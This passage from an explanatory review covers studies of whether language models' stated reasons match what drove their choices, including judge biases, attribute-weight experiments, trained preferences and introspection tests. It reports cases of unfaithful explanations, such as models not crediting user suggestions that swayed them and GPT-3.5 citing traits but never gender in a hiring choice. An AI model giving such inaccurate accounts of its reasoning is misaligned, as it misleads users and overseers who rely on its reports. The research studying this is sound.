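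They also tested their regression on new pairs that differed in one feature and were as alike as possible in the others, which Lehmann and colleagues did not do. The results correlated with the fitted weights' predictions at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of 5 and 8 percentage points. This agreement is much stronger support for a set of weights than accuracy on held-out choices, because the new pairs test each feature separately. The test also showed that raw win rates can be very misleading. Multiples of ten won only 37 to 52 percent of the ordinary comparisons, depending on the model, but about 81 to 85 percent of the matched ones.

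Similar cues affect language models used as judges to grade other models' answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second answer 61 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 53 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 52 percent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position effects in reward models too, which score answers during training and could pass the bias on to the models being trained. The Gemma and Qwen judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) strongly preferred longer answers.

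Whether length is a bad cue depends on the dataset. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to each of 19 judges' verdicts, drawing on a collection of 50,013 pairs of answers. Always picking the longer answer would match the reference verdict 79 percent of the time in one dataset and 27 percent in another. A judge that weights length heavily could therefore appear very accurate on one dataset and very inaccurate on another while behaving the same way on both.

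Such cues also influence people. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 contests in which users of a French website voted for one of two AI answers. A model using formatting, length and vocabulary classified 64 percent of the votes correctly, though it was tested on the same data it was fitted to. Bold type was associated with 20 percent higher odds of winning when the model included only formatting. This fell to 11 percent when the model also included length and vocabulary, because answers with more bold type tended to differ in those two ways as well.

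LLMBar separates surface from substance most clearly, because its questions are written so that the answer that looks better is worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) found in *Opening LLM Judges* that 50 judges agreed with the human verdict on these questions only 46 percent of the time, slightly below chance, even after cancelling out the effect of answer order. A probe on the same judges' activations identified the better answer far more often, so the judges' wrong verdicts, like many of the wrong answers about rivers, did not necessarily come from a lack of information.

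## The reason a model names and the weights in its choices

When one drug works better and another is safer, the choice between them depends on how much each quality counts. A model that explains its choice by saying efficacy mattered most is making a claim about how it weighted those qualities. Freedman and Toni tested such claims by having models pick one of two options and name the attribute that mattered most. They then compared that attribute with the one that drove the choice according to a proxy model fitted to the same model's earlier choices.

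### Two profiles and one named attribute

The problems covered drugs, policies and software. Each option was an invented profile that rated four attributes as low, medium or high. Drugs were rated on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence; policies on effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation; and software on reliability, capability, maintainability and ease of adoption. The profiles contained nothing else, so a model had little besides the ratings and the order of presentation on which to base its choice.

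The model had to answer on a single line with only a letter and an attribute, such as "A. Efficacy". This self-explanation is too short to show that two attributes mattered equally, or that the model had no particular reason.

Freedman and Toni wrote 400 training problems and 100 test problems for each theme. They presented each problem in four versions that varied the order, and asked each version three times. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without thinking, and collected 4,800 training replies and 1,200 test replies per theme for each of these eight settings. For the two GPT-5 models, "thinking" meant low rather than minimal reasoning effort, and for Ministral it meant using the separately released reasoning version. All four models are small and well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

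### How the proxy model picks a driver

Each theme and setting had its own proxy model, with one weight for each of the four attributes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability of picking option A, and each d is A's level on an attribute minus B's. If the right-hand side is positive, the proxy model predicts A. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted option, so an attribute that favours the other option cannot be the driver, however large its contribution.

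Take a proxy model for drugs with b₀ at zero and these weights:

| Attribute | Weight | A's level minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Safety | 1.0 | −2 | −2.0 |
| Durability | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | +0.5 |

A sum of 0.5 gives drug A a probability of 0.62, so the proxy model predicts A. Safety has the largest contribution in absolute terms, but it favours B, so the driver is efficacy.

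The scoring accepts only one reason as correct, so it counts picking A and naming durability as a mismatch. This is a little harsh, because durability was also needed to predict A. Without it, the sum would be −0.5 and the prediction would change to B.

Even if the proxy model in this example is exactly right, the language model will pick B 38 percent of the time. When it does, safety is the sensible reason to give, because it is the only attribute on which B is better. Freedman and Toni's main score would count that reason as a mismatch, because the driver for the predicted option is still efficacy. In some other analyses, they instead calculate the driver for the option the language model chose, so safety would be correct.

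The driver rule does work well for the chooser that decides by efficacy and uses the other attributes only to break ties. Efficacy is the driver whenever the drugs differ in efficacy, so such a chooser could pass this test by describing itself truthfully.

### How often the reasons matched

The proxy models predicted 80.4 percent of the held-out choices. The named attribute matched the driver 61.0 percent of the time (95 percent interval 59.7 to 62.4).

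| Theme | Choices the proxy model predicts | Choices equal weights predict | Named attribute is the driver | Top-scored attribute is the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 70.3% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| All three | 80.4% | 69.2% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

The rule in the equal-weights column treats all four attributes alike. It does 11 points worse than the fitted weights, so the models favour some attributes over others. Part of the difference may come from ties, though, because the equal-weights rule always picks A when the sum is zero, and the fitted weights hardly ever give a sum of exactly zero.

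The last column comes from a separate prompt, in which the model rated how decisive each attribute difference was, from 0 to 1, without choosing an option. Freedman and Toni gave each score a plus or minus sign depending on which option the attribute favoured, and took the attribute with the largest score. This attribute matched the driver about as often as the directly named one did. The scores were more repeatable, with pairs of repeats agreeing on the top attribute 68.7 percent of the time against 62.4 percent for the direct answers, but they were no closer to the proxy model.

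Thinking changed how some models used those scores. Without thinking, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 gave a positive score to most attributes on which the two options were tied, even though a tied attribute favours neither option and so can't have decided the choice. With thinking, they almost never did this. Ministral made the same mistake even in its reasoning version. These scores didn't affect the results in the table, because tied attributes dropped out of the calculation.

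The models did not name attributes at random. Two control versions of the drug theme each included an irrelevant attribute, packaging symmetry in one and the thickness of the label's border in the other. The models named the irrelevant attribute in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of their replies. According to the proxy models, it was the driver slightly more often, in 1.1 to 1.6 percent of cases. That could reflect real influence that the models did not report, but errors of that size are also normal in a fitted regression.

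Freedman and Toni tried two other proxy models to see whether the 61 percent depended on the formula. One had separate weights for one-step and two-step differences. The other looked up each combination of differences in a table, which in principle allows any interaction between attributes. Agreement on the reason was almost the same, at 60.9 and 60.5 percent. However, the table is a weak test of interactions. Four differences with five values each make 625 combinations, and there were only 400 training problems, so the additive model's prediction often had to be used instead. The three proxy models also differed on the driver in 4 to 7 percent of the cases, so no set of reasons could have agreed fully with all of them.

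### What 61 percent is worth

Naming one of four attributes at random would match the driver 25 percent of the time. But a model with no insight into its weights could do much better by avoiding absurd answers. In the worked example, only efficacy and durability favour drug A, so a model that guesses between them has an even chance of being right.

Suppose low, medium and high are equally likely for every attribute, and the chooser gives all four attributes the same weight. By a rough calculation, exactly one attribute will favour the chosen option in about 27 percent of problems, two in 50 percent, three in 20 percent and all four in the rest. A model that named one of the favourable attributes at random would name the driver about 60 percent of the time.

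The 60 percent figure, though close to 61 percent, is not comparable with it, because it assumes that the driver favours the option the model chose, whereas the main score uses the option the proxy model predicted. That prediction was wrong in 19.6 percent of cases, and in those cases a sensible reason cannot match the driver, since no attribute favours both options. Random but sensible answers would therefore score about 48 percent on the main measure, and perfectly accurate ones about 80 percent. If the real problems resemble these imaginary ones, 61 percent is about two-fifths of the way from 48 to 80. Where the proxy model predicted the choice correctly, the models may have named the driver as much as 76 percent of the time (61.0 divided by 80.4).

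Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ran into the same difficulty with raw agreement in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They asked models questions about their own behaviour, such as which part of a prompt would affect the output most if removed. A model whose answer changes in only 5 percent of cases can score 95 percent by always predicting no change, so they compare each score with that of a dummy predictor, which uses the model's overall behaviour but no information about the particular case. For Freedman and Toni's problems, a dummy predictor would always name whichever attribute is most often the driver. A tougher predictor would name the attribute with the largest weight among those favouring the choice, and beating it would be much better evidence of insight into individual choices.

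AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, recommend Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. An agreement of 61 percent gives a kappa of 0.48 if chance agreement is 25 percent but 0.25 if it is 48 percent, so the choice of baseline roughly halves the model's apparent insight.

AlMarri and colleagues found lower agreement in their own experiment. Four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predicted outcomes such as bankruptcy from a table of figures, and separately labeled each feature's impact as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers compared these labels with SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature moves the prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other features. When the models also gave a short explanation, their labels matched the SHAP values for 29 to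 57 percent of features, depending on the model, while guessing would match 33 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the question, because a "positive" impact on a bankruptcy prediction could mean that the feature makes bankruptcy more likely, that it is good for the company, or just that it is useful to know. The models also predicted the outcomes poorly, so they may not have had much of a policy to describe.

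### Reasons that change when the question is repeated

Freedman and Toni found that two replies to the same problem, compared across its four versions and three samples, named the same attribute 62.4 percent of the time. This limits how well any fixed answer could match the replies. For example, if a model names efficacy in 75 percent of its replies and durability in the rest, two replies will agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625, and the best fixed answer, efficacy, will match 75 percent of them. Other splits give different figures, but pairwise agreement is the sum of each answer's squared share, so the most common answer's share can't exceed the square root of the agreement, which here is 0.79. If the attribute driving the choice stays the same across repeats, the models' stated reasons could therefore have matched it at most about 79 percent of the time.

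The same reasoning applies to the choices, which agreed in 73.3 percent of pairs. Predictions that ignore the order of presentation could be right at most 86 percent of the time, so a proxy model that is right 80.4 percent of the time captures most of what can be predicted without knowing the order.

Some of the variation in the reasons is also appropriate, because a model that picks drug A once and drug B the next time should give a different reason. If the models always named an attribute that favoured their choice, two replies with the same choice gave the same reason about 85 percent of the time (62.4 divided by 73.3), which is fairly stable for a one-word answer about a close decision.

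Still, inconsistency does not seem to be the main cause of the mismatches. If it were, taking the most common of the twelve replies should cancel much of the noise and bring the reasons closer to the driver. This seems to have helped with choices, since the most common choice matched the proxy model's prediction 87.0 percent of the time. But the most common reason matched the driver only 57.2 percent of the time, with an interval of 49 to 64 percent, which leaves room for a small improvement on 61 percent but not a large one.

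### Close calls

A mismatch matters less when two attributes contributed almost equally. If efficacy contributes 1.5 and durability 1.4, a tiny error in either weight could reverse their order, so naming durability would hardly be misleading. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0 percent of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0 percent in the quarter with the largest. For the scores, the rates were 55.3 and 18.8 percent. These figures use the driver for the option the model actually chose, which is probably why the mismatch in the smallest-gap quarter is only slightly higher than the overall rate of 39 percent.

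This is the study's best evidence that the models' reasons carry information about their weights, but a large gap also makes the question easier, which weakens this evidence. In many of the cases with a clear driver, probably only one attribute favoured the chosen option, so any sensible answer would be correct. Separating the two explanations would require comparing wide and narrow gaps among problems with the same number of favourable attributes. Even where the proxy model shows a clear driver, about one in nine of the stated reasons is wrong, and close calls cannot explain these errors.

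Poorly matched measures, the problem in Chen and colleagues' data, are unlikely to explain them either, because the model and the regression both use the ratings given in the profile, such as "Efficacy: high". Chen and colleagues also consider whether weights shift systematically with context, which is harder to rule out here. A model might weigh safety more heavily when efficacy is already high, and the training data are too sparse to detect much of this.

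A setting with more attributes gave a similar result. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, both without thinking, chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, each rated on six attributes. The proxy models predicted 84.7 percent of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0 percent of Qwen3's. Even under the more lenient definition of the driver, the named attribute matched it only 64.4 percent of the time for GPT-5-mini and 56.0 percent for Qwen3. Qwen3's choices were therefore more predictable, but it named the driver less often. Asking models for numerical weights instead of a single attribute also gives partial agreement. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), two models trained to have particular preferences reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those in their choices. Like the correlations for people, these do not convert into a percentage of matching reasons.

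### Removing the named attribute and the fitted one

When the stated reason and the proxy model disagree, the agreement rate cannot show which is wrong. Freedman and Toni therefore changed only one attribute in each problem and asked again. They either deleted the attribute from both profiles or set it to medium in both.

The first check was whether attributes with larger fitted weights had larger effects. In Ministral's software choices, reliability, capability, maintainability and ease of adoption had 38, 28, 20 and 14 percent of the total weight. When set to medium, they accounted for 37, 30, 19 and 13 percent of the total effect on the choices. The match was less close in Qwen3's policy choices, where effectiveness had 40 percent of the weight and 45 percent of the effect, and two middle attributes with nearly equal weights ranked in the opposite order by effect. In GPT-5-mini's drug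 choices, too, the attributes with more weight caused more disruption.

They then tested 314 held-out cases from these three settings in which the model had named one attribute and the proxy model had picked another. Deleting the attribute the proxy model had picked changed the choice in 186 cases (59.2 percent), while deleting the one the model had named changed it in 113 (36.0 percent). Setting the attribute to medium for both drugs gave nearly the same result, 59.6 against 30.6 percent. A model might treat a missing rating as a bad sign, but that can't explain a changed choice when both drugs are rated medium.

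This is stronger evidence than another regression would have been, because a proxy model can predict well with the wrong weights. Here the language model itself made a new choice, and comparing that choice with the old one requires no fitted formula. When the language model's stated reason conflicted with the proxy model's weights, the weights usually pointed to the attribute that mattered more.

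The named attribute may still have contributed to the choice in the other 64 percent of cases. If the two drugs in the worked example were equally safe, efficacy and durability would together give drug A a lead of 2.5. Both would contribute to the choice, but A would still win if either one were deleted. For the same reason, the proxy model was not necessarily wrong in the 41 percent of cases where deleting its driver had no effect.

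Some of the changed choices must also be noise. In the hospital setting, switching the least influential attribute to medium still changed 9 percent of GPT-5-mini's choices and 11 percent of Qwen3's, presumably in part because the models do not always make the same choice when given the same case again. The noise may well be higher in disputed cases, which are likely to be closer calls than average. It affects both removals, so it should not create the 23-point gap between them, but it does mean that the true effect of deleting the named attribute is smaller than 36 percent.

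Results on the hospital problems suggest a possible source of wrong reasons. Setting service continuity to medium, so that the plans were equal on it, changed 23 percent of Qwen3's choices, more than for any other attribute. Doing the same with threat reduction had the largest effect on its stated reasons, changing 42 percent of them. A model can't sensibly cite an attribute on which the plans are equal, so the 42 percent largely reflects how often Qwen3 had been naming threat reduction. People would expect that attribute to matter most in a question about cyberattacks. Qwen3 may have been naming it because it was the obvious answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers cited plausible causes, though one model in one setting is weak evidence for this.

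### Influences that would not make good reasons

Efficacy, safety and reliability are all legitimate grounds for a choice. A model that names safety when efficacy decided its choice has misjudged its priorities, but it has not hidden anything its user would object to. Freedman and Toni's results therefore mostly show how well models identify their priorities. They provide little evidence about whether a model would disclose that it had followed a surface cue. The control versions included irrelevant attributes, but these hardly influenced the choices, so the models had almost no such influence to disclose.

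In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o-mini, repeatedly pick one of five invented hotels and give a reason in a sentence or two. They randomly varied seven attributes and the order of the list, so they could measure the average effect of each directly from the choices. Raising the guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and raising the price from $129 to $249 lowered it by 30.0 points. Moving a hotel from first to last on the list lowered it by 3.7 points.

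Baig and colleagues then compared each attribute's share of the total influence with how often the reasons mentioned it. The rank correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the twelve models. With only eight items to rank, the lowest correlation could be due to chance, but all twelve were positive. List position accounted for 4 percent of the influence and appeared in at most 0.7 percent of the reasons. Whether the hotel belonged to a chain accounted for 2 percent of the influence, yet it appeared in 55 percent of one model's reasons.

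Both gaps also have fairly innocent explanations. List position barely affected most models' choices, so there was little to report. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. The count of mentions relied on keywords, so a phrase like "this independent hotel has excellent reviews" would presumably count as citing the lack of a chain, although it may only be description. The comparison also pools thousands of choices, so it tests how well a model describes its general policy, whereas Freedman and Toni tested individual decisions. In a result relevant to both studies, no attribute's effect moved by more than 0.8 points when the model had to write its reason before its choice, so a short reason seems to have had almost no influence on the decision that followed.

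*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-3.5 choosing between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. With only the genders swapped, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender. The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between how much each factor changes the answer and how often the explanations cite it. This measure doesn't require singling out one factor as the reason for a choice, and a factor that has a large effect but is never mentioned lowers the score.

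Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, applied a removal test to eleven frontier models. The user suggested an answer, and the model had to end its reply with a line saying what it had relied on, or "none". They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present and at most once in four tries without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of four tries without the suggestion, or did not follow the suggestion. They left out the cases in between. Repeating the question removes much of the noise that makes a single changed choice hard to interpret.

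Freedman and Toni scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of how often a model credits suggestions that influenced its choice and how often it refrains from crediting those that didn't. Chance is 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited influential suggestions only 1 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71 percent of the time, but it also credited 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference, so it seems to have credited suggestions by default. GPT-5.5 distinguished between them better, crediting 55 percent of the influential suggestions and 23 percent of the others.

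These scores are much closer to chance than the 61 percent for drugs, policies and software. The difference in tasks could explain part of the gap, since that task required the model to name one of four attributes, while this one always allows "none". Scores above chance can also mislead in this test. Zhou and colleagues found that a rule crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score 0.76 to 0.89 on the open models they studied, without any knowledge of what the model would otherwise have answered. The rule works because a model seldom reaches a wrong suggested answer on its own. When the suggestion is correct, the rule scores close to chance for the Qwen models, and this is when a user most needs to know whether the model agrees with the suggestion or is only repeating it.

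Zhou and colleagues also trained models to do better, and the results depended on which part of the output they trained. A model trained to acknowledge suggestions in its chain of thought scored 0.74 there but stayed at 0.50 in the final line, which the user sees. When they instead trained Qwen3-8B on corrected versions of the final line, its score rose from 0.49 to 0.86.

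## Models trained to follow known preferences

When a model reports that efficacy decided its choice of drug, the report may reflect how heavily efficacy weighed in the choice, or it may only be the obvious answer. To get round this problem, some researchers generate random preference weights, train a model to choose by them, and then ask the model what its preferences are. Random weights can't be inferred from common sense, so an accurate report has to draw on something the model learned in training. The design also removes some of the doubt about using a weighted sum as the proxy model. A weighted sum generated the choices that the model was trained on, so it is at least a reasonable description of what the model learned.

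Betley and colleagues, in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), used a simpler version of this method. They trained models on behaviour that showed a broad tendency, such as taking risks, and found that the models could then describe the tendency. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and Morales asked for much more detail, with five numbers for each kind of choice.

### A hundred characters with random tastes

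Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Jason Bourne buying a central vacuum system. Each character shopped for one kind of thing, described by five quantities. For each quantity, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100. A negative weight means the character prefers less of that quantity.

Suppose Macbeth's weight is 60 on floor area and −90 on ceiling height, and two condos are equal on everything else. The scoring rule first rescales each quantity so that the bottom of its range is 0 and the top is 1. If condo A is at 0.5 for area and 0.8 for ceiling height, it scores 60 × 0.5 − 90 × 0.8 = −42. If condo B is at 0.25 and 0.2, it scores 60 × 0.25 − 90 × 0.2 = −3. Macbeth therefore chooses condo B, which is smaller and has lower ceilings.

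The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, without including the weights in the training data. They then collected new choices from the models and used logistic regression to estimate five weights per character. To get the reports, they showed the model a pair of options in a separate conversation and asked how heavily it had weighted each quantity in its decision, from −100 to 100. The model had made no choices in that conversation from which it could infer the weights.

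| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights and fitted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Fitted weights and the original model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fitted weights and the trained model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models learned the preferences well but not perfectly, so the other rows use the fitted weights, which describe the model's actual choices rather than the preferences it was trained to follow. The second row tests whether a model could guess the weights from common sense. The original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, could report almost nothing about the weights. The small value for GPT-4o, 0.10, may reflect ordinary taste, since Plunkett and colleagues suspect that the trained models still leaned slightly towards what most people want,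 such as a larger condo.

### What a correlation of 0.54 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of numbers have in common. This is 29 percent for 0.54 and 25 percent for 0.50, so most of the variation in the reports was unrelated to the weights behind the choices. If both sets of numbers roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 means that for two attributes picked at random, the one with the higher weight also has the higher reported weight about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At 0.75, the figure is about 77 percent.

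Some of the gap is measurement error, because the regression estimates each weight imperfectly and a model asked twice may give different numbers. The reports are therefore probably somewhat closer to the true weights than 0.54 suggests.

A correlation of this size also doesn't require the model to know how large each weight is. A model might know only whether Macbeth likes or dislikes each feature and answer 100 or −100 accordingly. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, its reports would correlate with them at 0.87. If it got the direction right only 81 percent of the time, the correlation would be 0.54. Plunkett and colleagues describe what the models report as complex and quantitative. That may be right, but a model that remembered only likes and dislikes, and some of those wrongly, could produce the same correlation. Even that would be a real result, because nobody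 could guess preferences such as Macbeth's for low ceilings.

### Training on accurate reports

In a second round of training, the researchers gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which corresponds to about 55 percent of the variation. One character's weights can't be used to predict another's, so the models could not have been copying answers and must have learned something more general about how to report.

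The models may have got better at retrieving their weights, or they may only have understood the question better. "How heavily did you weight noise?" is ambiguous when the character hates noise. A model could reasonably answer 90 to mean that noise mattered a great deal, but the scoring would compare this with a fitted weight of −90. Correct examples would clear up the misunderstanding without improving the model's knowledge of itself. The models that AlMarri and colleagues tested may have similarly misunderstood the word "positive".

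Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the people in Morris and colleagues' study of homes. The comparison is loose because those participants received no coaching with correct answers, and their correlations were calculated within each person, whereas the figures for the models pool 500 attributes across 100 characters.

Researchers have also tried using a separate component to give models the ability to report on their own behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes "introspection adapters", add-on modules trained on many altered versions of one model, each paired with a description of how its behaviour changed. The test is whether an adapter can make a version left out of its training describe its own change.

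### Preferences that nobody instilled

A model would be of limited use if it could report only the preferences researchers had trained into it, so Plunkett and colleagues added 100 characters whose choices the models had not been trained on. When asked which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, for example, a model had to rely on its own assumptions. The researchers again fitted weights to the models' choices and compared those weights with the ones the models reported. The correlations were 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini before any training on accurate reports, and 0.71 and 0.70 afterwards.

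This is good evidence that the training carries over to new material, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result with random weights. A model that assumes people like cheap, tasty cereal will choose cheap, tasty cereal for Valjean. If asked for the weights, it can use the same assumption to produce a list that matches its choices, even if it has no access to how it chose. Anyone with ordinary views about cereal could guess the weights about as well. The rise to 0.7 doesn't rule this out, because a model that has learned to use the scale properly will also express its common sense more accurately.

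The obvious control is to have another model guess the weights, or to ask what an AI model in general would choose. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran controls of this kind on other behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They tested twelve models on nine evaluations and asked each model to predict in which situations its own rates would be high or low. Even when a model could see the exact test questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at only 0.24 on average. Its predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated with its behaviour about as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated better, at 0.35.

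A model may find it easier to report attribute weights than how often it caves in to users. But without the general question, the models' answers in that study would have looked like modest self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at predicting their behaviour, but only for the kind of question they had trained on. The training also changed the behaviour, so a model could end up describing what it used to do. Researchers who train a model to report its native weights therefore need to measure those weights again afterwards.

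### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

Outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4o's internal workings, so the first study could not show how the model produced its reports. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the study on five open Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6B to 32B parameters. They left each original network unchanged and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters attached to its layers. As before, they used 100 characters with five random weights each and trained the models only on choices. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the fitted weights and the reported ones.

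Before this training, every model above 0.6B reported its weights better than chance, and larger models were more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense was shaping both the choices and the reports, as it may have for Valjean's cereal. Training on random preferences removed that advantage. Models of all five sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between instilled and fitted weights, but only the 32B model began to recover its ability to report those weights.

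The researchers then tried 15 other training configurations for the 32B model and kept the best. After 1,000 training steps, its fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the instilled ones, but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. At 32 choices per step, the model had seen roughly 320 choices per character when it could choose well and 960 when it could also explain its choices. GPT-4o had reached a faithfulness of 0.54 with 50 choices per character, repeated three times.

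A model can therefore learn to report its preferences accurately without training on any reports. The run doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the configuration partly for its faithfulness. Of the two Gemma 4 models they also tried, only the 31B model combined good choices with accurate reports, and only in some runs. In those runs, choices and reports improved together, so the long delay may be specific to Qwen3 or to that one configuration.

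The delay also shrinks when the model can use a chain of thought during testing. The same Qwen3 run then gave comparatively faithful reports throughout, with no early collapse. This result comes from one run, and the study doesn't explain it. The model may have used its chain of thought to imagine what the character would choose, then inferred the weights from those choices, much as an outside researcher would.

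The oddest result came from the 4B and 8B models, which chose well but had clearly negative faithfulness. If Gregor Samsa's choices favoured noisy washing machines, these models tended to report that he wanted a quiet one. Random reports would average zero faithfulness, and so would reports based on common sense, since the preference weights were random. The reports must therefore have somehow reflected the learned preferences in reverse. Atkinson and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on where in the network the preferences end up.

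### Where the network stores a preference

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Atkinson and colleagues gradually removed the adapter from the 64 layers of the 32B model, starting from either end, and recorded when the choices and reports stopped following the instilled weights. In the faithful model from step 3,000, this happened five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one from step 1,000. They suggest that a model already has some machinery for putting stored information into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if the network stores it in an early enough layer.

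Two models that differ in one respect usually differ in others, so the researchers also tested the idea within a single model by controlling which layers could learn the preferences. After ordinary training, the 14B model chose well but reported its preferences inaccurately. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, it still learned to choose well, and its reports became much more accurate. When they froze the early layers and trained the later ones, the faithfulness of its reports was around zero or negative.

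In the second experiment, freezing only the first five layers left the model free to store its preferences in layers 10 to 20, which seems to help, but its reports were still backwards. They improved only when the model could not store its preferences in later layers. This result is the basis for a tentative explanation of why the reports were backwards. The 14B model may store preferences both in early layers, where it can report them, and in later layers, where they mislead its reports, while the 4B and 8B models may store them only in later layers. Nobody has yet explained why late storage would reverse the reports and not just leave them uninformed.

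### A similarity score for choices and reports

If a faithful model uses the same stored preference to choose and to report, researchers should be able to identify it from its internals, without checking whether its reports are true. Atkinson and colleagues tried this on 32 pairs of models. For each pair, they took a new character and trained two small adapters on the same choices, one on the unfaithful model from step 1,000 and the other on the faithful model from step 3,000. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well and one had a faithfulness score above 0.9 and the other below 0.3.

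They then gradually turned each small adapter up from zero and estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the model's output when it was choosing and when it was reporting. They compared the two sets of contributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. Faithful models averaged 0.34 and unfaithful ones 0.08, a difference of 0.26 (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.36).

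The difference comes from which layers contributed most. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both the faithful and the unfaithful models. Contributions to choosing also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. When reporting, the unfaithful models seem to have relied on a layer where the adapter had not encoded the preference.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other task. To recover a given share of the adapter's effect, faithful models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as unfaithful ones. So in a faithful model, the parts that drive the report also have a large effect on the choice.

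The score cannot yet reliably show whether an individual model is faithful. Scores varied much more among faithful models (standard deviation 0.26) than among unfaithful ones (0.10). If the scores in each group are normally distributed, a randomly chosen faithful model would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82 percent of the time. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, and treat a high score as good evidence of faithfulness but a low score as weak evidence against it.

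A more basic problem is that every faithful model in the comparison was built on one base and every unfaithful model on another. The two bases differ by 2,000 steps of training, and anything else that changed during those steps could also have affected the score. In that sense the experiment compares two models, not 64. An experiment in the appendix avoids this problem by using only the step-1,000 model, which reported some of its 100 characters' preferences much better than others. It tests whether the score was higher for the characters whose preferences were reported better. It was, but barely. The correlation was 0.20, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. The paper describes this as "a sign of life", which seems fair.

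### Whether an accurate report is introspection

Even a perfectly accurate report of the weights would not show how the model produced it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, requires a report to be *grounded* as well as accurate, meaning that the report causally depends on the internal state it describes. For example, a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model learned to say so without having to examine its own architecture.

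Morris and Plunkett (2025) raise this objection to their own team's study in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They note that the same training could teach the model to avoid high ceilings when it chooses for Macbeth and, separately, to store the fact "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which it repeats when asked. The model's report would then be true without depending on whatever produces its choices. They compare this with a person who has read *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and correctly guesses that they are using a mental shortcut, because the book says that people generally do.

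The distinction matters in practice because if something later changed how the model chose but not the stored fact, the model would keep describing its old preference. Morris and Plunkett expect stored descriptions to be less reliable in unfamiliar situations, since training can't supply one for every case.

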